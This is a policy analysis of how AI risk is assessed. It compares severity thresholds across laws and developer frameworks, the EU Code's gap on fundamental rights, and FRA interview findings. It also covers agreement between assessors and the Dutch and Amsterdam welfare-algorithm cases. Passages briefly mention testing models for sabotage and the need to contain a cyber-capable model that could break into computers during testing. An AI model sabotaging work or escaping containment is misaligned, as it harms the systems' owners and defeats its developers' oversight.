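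OpenAI uses two very different sets of figures for severe harm. Its governance framework repeats California's numbers but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. An attack that killed five people and seriously injured 60 would pass California's threshold but not the framework's, although OpenAI presents these figures as an example of severe harm rather than a complete definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most serious risks, sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

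Anthropic used similar figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a number.

| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
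| OpenAI's governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | No number | No number |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No number |

This is severity-first screening with a very high threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. The argument is reasonable for a small team that must find out whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

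The words "single incident" exclude harm that is large in total but spread across many incidents. If 100 ambulance services used the call-ranking system from the earlier example, about 400 people a year would die or suffer permanent injury, but each call would be a separate incident with nowhere near 50 victims. Suicides linked to a chatbot would also count separately. Unfair job rejections by a model would not count at all, however many people were affected, because nobody dies and no property is damaged.

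### When a model crosses a level

Nobody can test directly whether a model will kill 50 people, so developers use capability levels as an early warning. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it tightened security against theft of the model and added filters for dangerous conversations. OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out.

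A more recent case is OpenAI's Astra. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It also announced stronger monitoring and security, partly in response to a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at this level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards.

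The safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Some safeguards must also start long before release, because a model that can break into other companies' computers could do so during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containment during research, close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

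Astra also shows how quickly a model can reach the top of a risk scale. OpenAI's description of the Critical level closely matches Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest in its governance framework. If Astra has reached Tier 3, OpenAI needs a fourth tier, because the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, so it may be preparing one.

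A developer can also weaken its own rules. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready for a more capable model, but dropped this promise in the third version of its policy in February 2026. As a signatory of the Code, it still must not proceed with a model whose systemic risks it considers unacceptable.

### The missing rights

Fundamental rights are one of the Code's five types of risk, but none of the four specified risks, which are compulsory, is mainly about them. Hacker and colleagues call this the "fundamental rights gap". The description of harmful manipulation, one of the four, mentions rights briefly. The gap resulted from a compromise during drafting between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and people who wanted to give equal weight to current harms such as discrimination.

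Developers still have to consider fundamental rights in their open-ended search for risks. But Hacker and colleagues expect attention to go to the four named risks, so they doubt that this requirement will lead developers or the AI Office to look closely at large-scale discrimination.

OpenAI's framework supports this prediction. The company describes a broad process for identifying risks but ends up with exactly the four that the Code names. It doesn't explain why discrimination or loss of privacy did not qualify. Researchers outside the companies can end up with the same list. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) graded 18 models using questions from 19 public safety tests, all sorted under the four specified risks. Anthropic's models got the best overall grade, a B+. A reader could easily assume that this grade covers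 fair treatment, which has no heading of its own. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 users, and only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent.

Developers do test for some other harms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests, covers weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage by the model. It also covers child safety, conversations about suicide, political even-handedness and social bias. Anthropic tested for social bias with a set of multiple-choice questions called BBQ. A typical question describes an old person and a young person and asks which of them is forgetful. The text doesn't include the answer, so the correct choice is that it can't be determined.

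This test covers non-discrimination only narrowly, because a model could answer every question correctly and still give slightly lower scores to job applications with foreign names. Anthropic also doesn't go through the rights in the EU Charter, so the card has no assessment of how the model could affect the rights to a fair trial or to social assistance, for example if judges or welfare offices relied on it. A high enough result on weapons triggers stronger safeguards, but Anthropic has set no bias score at which it would hold a model back.

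### Do other rules fill the gap?

A defender of the Code could reply that other rules cover these harms. A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model is usually a high-risk system, so Article 9 requires its provider to look for discrimination. The provider knows who will use the tool and for which jobs, while the model's developer can only guess. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights, including the effects of any AI they have built in.

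The reply is partly persuasive. Whether a difference in scores keeps anyone from getting a job depends on how the employer uses the scores. The Code would also be poorly suited to regulating recruitment, because it doesn't apply to the many smaller models that can discriminate just as much. But the other rules leave at least four gaps.

First, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, while the rules for recruitment tools don't apply until December 2027.

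Many uses also go unnoticed. A manager can paste 50 job applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. Hardly any manager will know this, let alone carry out a risk assessment.

A bias can be too small for each company to detect and still affect many people. Suppose a model leads recruitment tools to shortlist 18% of applicants from one group and 20% of equally qualified applicants from another. A provider that tests its tool on 1,000 applications from each group has only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Most providers would find no such difference and release their tools. If a million people from the first group apply through these tools each year, the bias keeps 20,000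 of them off a shortlist. The model's developer could test 20,000 applications from each group, which would almost certainly reveal the bias.

Finally, the provider of a recruitment tool often can't repair the model it is built on. The provider can adjust the tool's scores or switch to another model, but many competing models may have learned the same bias from similar data. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or the information supplied with it. The model's developer could retrain the model once and improve every product built on it.

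The reply therefore works for harms that arise from one particular use, but is weak for harms that the same model causes in many products. The developer should test the model for those harms and give the results to the companies that build on it.

The Act makes it difficult to add discrimination to the Code's list of specified risks, which would be the obvious remedy. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that a risk is "specific" to the most advanced models only if it is significantly greater in them than in less advanced ones. Discrimination may be equally bad in old and new models, in which case it would not count as systemic however many people it harmed. The Code's drafters could not remove that condition. Hacker and colleagues want lawmakers to define systemic risk without considering how advanced a model is, and to decide separately which developers must assess it.

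## How well does this work in practice?

The AI Act does not yet require providers and deployers to assess high-risk systems, so most of the evidence about practice comes from people who already build or use such systems and from a few governments that tried their own systems on the public.

### What providers and deployers do now

The most detailed study is *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). FRA held 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025 about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

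| Interviewees | Asylum | Public benefits | Employment | Education | Law enforcement | All areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Deployers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Both at once | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Outside experts | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| **All** | **10** | **9** | **7** | **6** | **6** | **38** |

None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some had informal substitutes. One company met every quarter to discuss the assumptions behind its test data. An asylum authority that uses AI to search for information about applicants' home countries treated it as an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the applicants' rights.

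People were more aware of discrimination than in FRA's previous study, from 2020. Other rights rarely came up, even the one most obviously at stake:

| Area | A system FRA asked about | A right that no interviewee in this area mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Assesses how well young children read | Education |
| Employment | Ranks job applicants | Freedom to choose an occupation and engage in work |
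| Law enforcement | Estimates whether a theft report is false | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
| Public benefits | Classifies applicants' health for social insurance | Social security and social assistance |

Some of them had noticed the harm but hadn't connected it with a right in the Charter. Several people in education knew that their system could misjudge a child's reading, and a provider in public benefits mentioned lost income. Still, a developer who thinks of a wrong score as a technical error is less likely to ask how it affects a child's schooling.

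In law enforcement, the only provider and one of the two deployers knew of no particular risk to fundamental rights. FRA also spoke to six members of the public in a country where police use the software that looks for false reports. Several of them worried about bias, and their main concern was secrecy about how the police use AI.

The other deployer in law enforcement uses a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour, and said two audits had found no bias. An outside expert told FRA that the same system seems to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. Both could be right, because the audits looked for bias related to the variables the system uses. If ethnicity was not one of them, the auditors may never have compared Roma prisoners with others.

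Most interviewees relied on people to check the system's output as a safeguard. FRA found that it was mostly unclear why they had chosen their safeguards and whether anyone had tested them.

The study is small, and FRA does not claim it is representative. FRA had trouble finding people willing to talk, which it thinks may reflect a lack of trust. Organisations with something to hide were probably the least willing, so the sample may make practice look better than it is. Because FRA promised anonymity, nobody else can check its account of a particular system.

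The interviews also took place before the Commission published its draft guidelines or its draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Some of these organisations may have improved since then, but there seems to be no newer survey to show it. The July 2026 delay has also given them less reason to hurry.

### Classifying one's own system

Before a provider assesses anything under Article 9, it has to decide whether its system is high-risk. FRA chose systems that seemed likely to qualify, but some interviewees disagreed and others couldn't tell. People discussing the same system sometimes gave different answers.

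Some of their reasons have no basis in the Act. One person said a system wasn't high-risk because it didn't process personal data, and another because existing safeguards had removed every risk. A provider in the employment sector thought its software wasn't AI because it didn't use deep learning, but conceded that the software could threaten people's rights. Another interviewee warned that the definition of AI encourages companies to say they "do not do AI" and only have regression tools.

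Others wanted to use the exemption in Article 6(3). For example, the provider of a reading test for young children considered the test a narrow procedural task within a larger system. It is doubtful that the exemption applies, because software that evaluates a child's abilities probably profiles the child, which rules out the exemption.

A larger study cited by FRA found similar uncertainty. In a 2023 review of more than 100 AI systems that companies use, the Munich organisation appliedAI classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The review used a draft of the Act without the exemption, and providers can now also disagree about whether it applies. The many examples in the Commission's draft guidelines should settle some of the easier cases.

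These disagreements matter because providers classify their own systems. Two companies could sell nearly identical software, and only the one that classified it as high-risk would look for harms under Article 9.

### Do different assessors agree?

If two competent teams assess the same system, they should find roughly the same harms and give them similar grades. Researchers usually measure such agreement with a statistic that allows for luck, because raw percentages can mislead. Suppose two assessors each call 10 out of 100 harms "severe". If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because both would call most harms "not severe". If they actually agree on 85, *Cohen's kappa* is

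$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These values mean the same for *Krippendorff's alpha*, which also works with more than two assessors.

People can agree very well on technical questions. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four technical causes, using a rulebook they had refined together. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers rated how thoroughly evaluations of AI models covered seven kinds of social impact. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) took on a harder task, classifying incidents involving children by the type of harm and by what had gone wrong, and flagging the worst cases.

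| What people classified | Classified twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cause of a failure | 31 of 156 incidents | Kappa 0.89 |
| Coverage of social impacts, reports at a model's release | 140 ratings | Alpha 0.75 |
| Coverage of social impacts, later reports | 250 ratings | Alpha 0.83 |
| Type of harm to a child | 150 of 1,331 incidents | "Acceptable" |
| What went wrong, and worst cases | The same 150 incidents | "Moderate" |

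The flag for worst cases is probably the closest of these to a severity grade, and it is among the judgements people agreed on least.

People can also agree well on average but hardly agree on a particular category. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had two people label how organisations had responded to AI incidents. Of all the labels that either person applied, 66% were applied by both. But for one category, protections against conflicts of interest, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.17.

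All of these people classified something that had already happened or been written down. A provider has to predict harms, often without set rules, so its assessors will probably agree with each other less. Nobody seems to have asked independent teams to assess the same unreleased system and measured how closely their lists of harms and severity grades matched. Until somebody does, a single team's severity grade is one opinion, even if it is carefully documented.

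In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk from 1 to 5. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could change their own, so any agreement in the final ratings was not reached independently.

The scale could also make experts seem to agree when they didn't. For physical harm, "substantial" stops at 99 casualties, and the next level, "severe", goes up to a million deaths. Two experts who both answered "severe" could therefore have been thinking of harms that differ by a factor of 10,000.

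Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity levels may not match across kinds of harm. They class both more than a million deaths and an authoritarian government that nobody can remove as "catastrophic", but suggest that the second might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. A provider that grades injuries and interferences with rights on one scale has the same problem.

Many tools now use language models to label or grade harms, and models tend to agree with each other more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered. Answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among the middle 90% of models, and from 0% to 70% among the middle 90% of researchers.

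This is weak evidence that the models are right, since they learn from much of the same text. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a similar pattern when one language model played several experts. The simulated experts varied less than real ones, possibly because the personas weren't very different from one another. The real experts also always estimated a higher risk when an AI system could do harder tasks, while the simulated ones did so less consistently.

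Models may also underrate risks. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models' ratings of cybersecurity risks correlated with those of human experts. But senior staff and specialists consistently gave higher ratings than the models, and agreed well among themselves. If five language models give a provider the same rating, that is therefore weaker evidence than the same rating from five experts.

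Models seem more useful for sorting than for grading. In the study of responses to incidents, a language model agreed with each of the two people more than the people agreed with each other. But how well models sort depends on the type of text. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used the votes of three models to classify 6,639 incidents. The labels were less dependable for the 342 news stories about harm, such as discrimination by an algorithm, than for the rest, which were technical reports of security flaws.

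### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government used an algorithm to pick out parents who might be cheating the childcare benefits system. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The public learned of the algorithm in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

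Amnesty International reports that some people in the families lost their jobs or homes because of the debts, and others became ill or divorced. The algorithm adapted itself over time without meaningful supervision and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

These harms were not hard to predict. Anyone who had asked what a false fraud accusation does to a family would have thought of debt, and probably of eviction. One expert told FRA that people never seemed to ask whether the system violated fundamental rights. So the failure began at the earliest step, identifying the harms. Monitoring failed too, because comparing false accusations against Dutch parents with those against other parents could have revealed the pattern while the system was running.

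An assessment might not have been enough, however. Amnesty says the algorithm reinforced the institution's existing bias linking ethnicity with crime. Officials who shared this bias could have completed the assessment and seen nothing wrong with the algorithm.

Other welfare agencies hadn't checked their models for bias either. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The French family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

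### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

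The city took nearly every precaution that experts recommend. It completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and several other reviews, according to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Consultation with welfare recipients, 2021–22 | They objected, and the city removed age and some other variables |
| Review by privacy bodies and the consultancy Deloitte | All approved |
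| Bias test, 2022 | The model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often |
| Correction and new test | The gap between nationalities almost disappeared |
| Live pilot, 2023 | New gaps appeared, and the model was no better than caseworkers |

The bias test found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city responded by *reweighting* the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants.

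In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city had intended. It overestimated how many people needed investigation because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed it, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the score needed to flag someone. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain than the excess flags.

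Some of the reversal may have been chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If we assume that half came from women and that the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a model that treated everybody alike would still show a gap of 22% or more between the sexes, in either direction, about one time in 11. The project manager said afterwards that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, but the city may also have had too little data to establish that it was.

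**What the city counted as fair.** The bias test also depended on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the model before the correction:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share who needed no investigation among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

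The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. But the third row shows that a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was 70% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. In the last row, Dutch applicants do worse. A city that wanted its model to look good could have reported only that row, which would have been risk hacking. Nothing suggests that Amsterdam chose its measure for this reason.

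No correction could have made all the rows equal. If one group really has more applications that need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure increases it on another. Correcting for nationality also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

Only the live pilot revealed the model's faults in real use. By then, real applicants bore the consequences, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The bias test before the pilot was useful but gave false reassurance after the correction, and the outside reviewers' approval turned out to be worth little.

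The welfare recipients got more right than the experts did. In March 2022, their 15-member Participation Council told the city that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that checking everybody with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city stopped the project 20 months later, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The council would probably have opposed even a model that worked, and the project manager believes that nothing could have persuaded it. But a bias test couldn't have settled the council's objection, which was about whether the city should check applicants this way at all.

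### What incident records can show

A researcher could test an assessment by checking whether the provider had listed the harms that later occurred. In principle, public databases of AI incidents make this possible. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes one such database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which contains about 1,500 incidents. The tracker grades each incident's severity for ten kinds of harm and separates direct harm from indirect harm.

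The difficulty is that the number of incidents in a database depends on three things at once:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose a database lists 50 incidents for a type of system in one year and 100 the next. If reporting stayed the same but people used the systems three times as much, the systems became a third less harmful per use. The count would also double if use and harm stayed the same but journalists reported twice as large a share of the harms.

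*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates use and harm separately and compares only trends. It gives no estimate if the plausible range for a figure spans more than a factor of 100.

This was tried on conversations in which Americans sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it had 12, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three were about safety tests, and three summarised many cases. Those three summaries probably account for nearly all of the increase in cases. One of them relied on OpenAI's own statement about its users, and a company that had published nothing would have looked much safer.

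The databases also cover some harms better than others. They rely mostly on news stories, so Mengesha and colleagues expect them to contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. Harms to rights are especially hard to find. In the study of 1,331 incidents involving children, the researchers put only two under human rights and civil liberties. Almost any serious harm to a child also affects the child's rights, so most incidents that affect rights must be under other headings.

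A recorded harm can therefore prove that an assessment missed something, but a lack of recorded harms doesn't prove that the assessment was complete. In the childcare scandal, officials had been making false accusations for years before the public knew about the algorithm, and a database built from news stories would have given no warning during that time.

Official reports may not help outsiders much. Under the AI Act, providers will report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. Providers don't have to publish their full risk assessments either, so a researcher who wants to compare predicted harms with actual ones will often have no record of either.

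### Paperwork or better design?

Sceptics say that organisations fill in the forms and then do what they had already planned. Critics said this about Amsterdam's Smart Check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said that the city had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea.

The city's entry in the Algorithm Register supports the charge in a small way. The September 2025 version still says that the model treats almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at finding applications to investigate. The pilot had contradicted this two years earlier. The entry lists the model as "out of use" but doesn't explain why.

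*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) offers more encouraging evidence. FRAIA is a Dutch questionnaire that officials use to discuss how an algorithm affects fundamental rights. Fifteen government projects tried it in 2023, with a moderator. Participants who had been sceptical were "always positively surprised" and said the discussions had given them new insights. They also found the process slow and had trouble getting all the necessary people to take part. Some worried that officials would treat the questionnaire as a box-ticking exercise and write whatever answers they wanted.

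This was close to a best case, because the organisations had volunteered and Utrecht University, which had developed FRAIA, guided about half of the projects. The university also helped to write the evaluation. Too few municipalities applied, so the organisers had to invite other public bodies. Some organisations that wanted to take part couldn't tell whether their technology was an algorithm or affected any rights. Participants' satisfaction is also weak evidence that the people affected were any safer.

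Better evidence would be a system that somebody changed because of what they found. FRA's interviews include a few:

- A user of the reading test thought that it might underrate children who speak another language at home. The provider was asked to adjust the texts and let schools register these children separately.
- An employer removed job applicants' addresses, which can reveal their social class, and used the distance to the workplace instead.
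- A provider of hiring software added adjustments for people with disabilities.

None of these organisations assessed fundamental rights in a structured way, so the changes came from people who paid attention to a particular group. Measuring a problem didn't always lead to a change. Another employer tested its system for bias by age and gender, which raised awareness but produced no new measures.

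Amsterdam provides the strongest evidence both for and against this approach. The city removed variables from the model after the consultation, retrained it after the bias test, and ended the project after the pilot. It had decided beforehand to judge the pilot by whether the model was unbiased and whether it did better than caseworkers, and an elected official was willing to stop the project when the model failed. The written assessments may have contributed by committing the city to monitor the model closely. But after completing them, the city was still confident enough to try the model on real applicants, so the assessments would not have protected anybody without the pilot.

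On this evidence, an assessment is likely to change a system if it includes a measurement that could reveal a problem and someone with the power to act on the result. Article 27 strictly requires only that the deployer send an authority a description of risks, which includes neither. Such a description could still help if it made the deployer examine something for the first time.

Even a good assessment covers only the proposed system. When Amsterdam tested Smart Check, it also tested its caseworkers, which hardly anyone does, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. After the pilot, the city went back to the caseworkers. It promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
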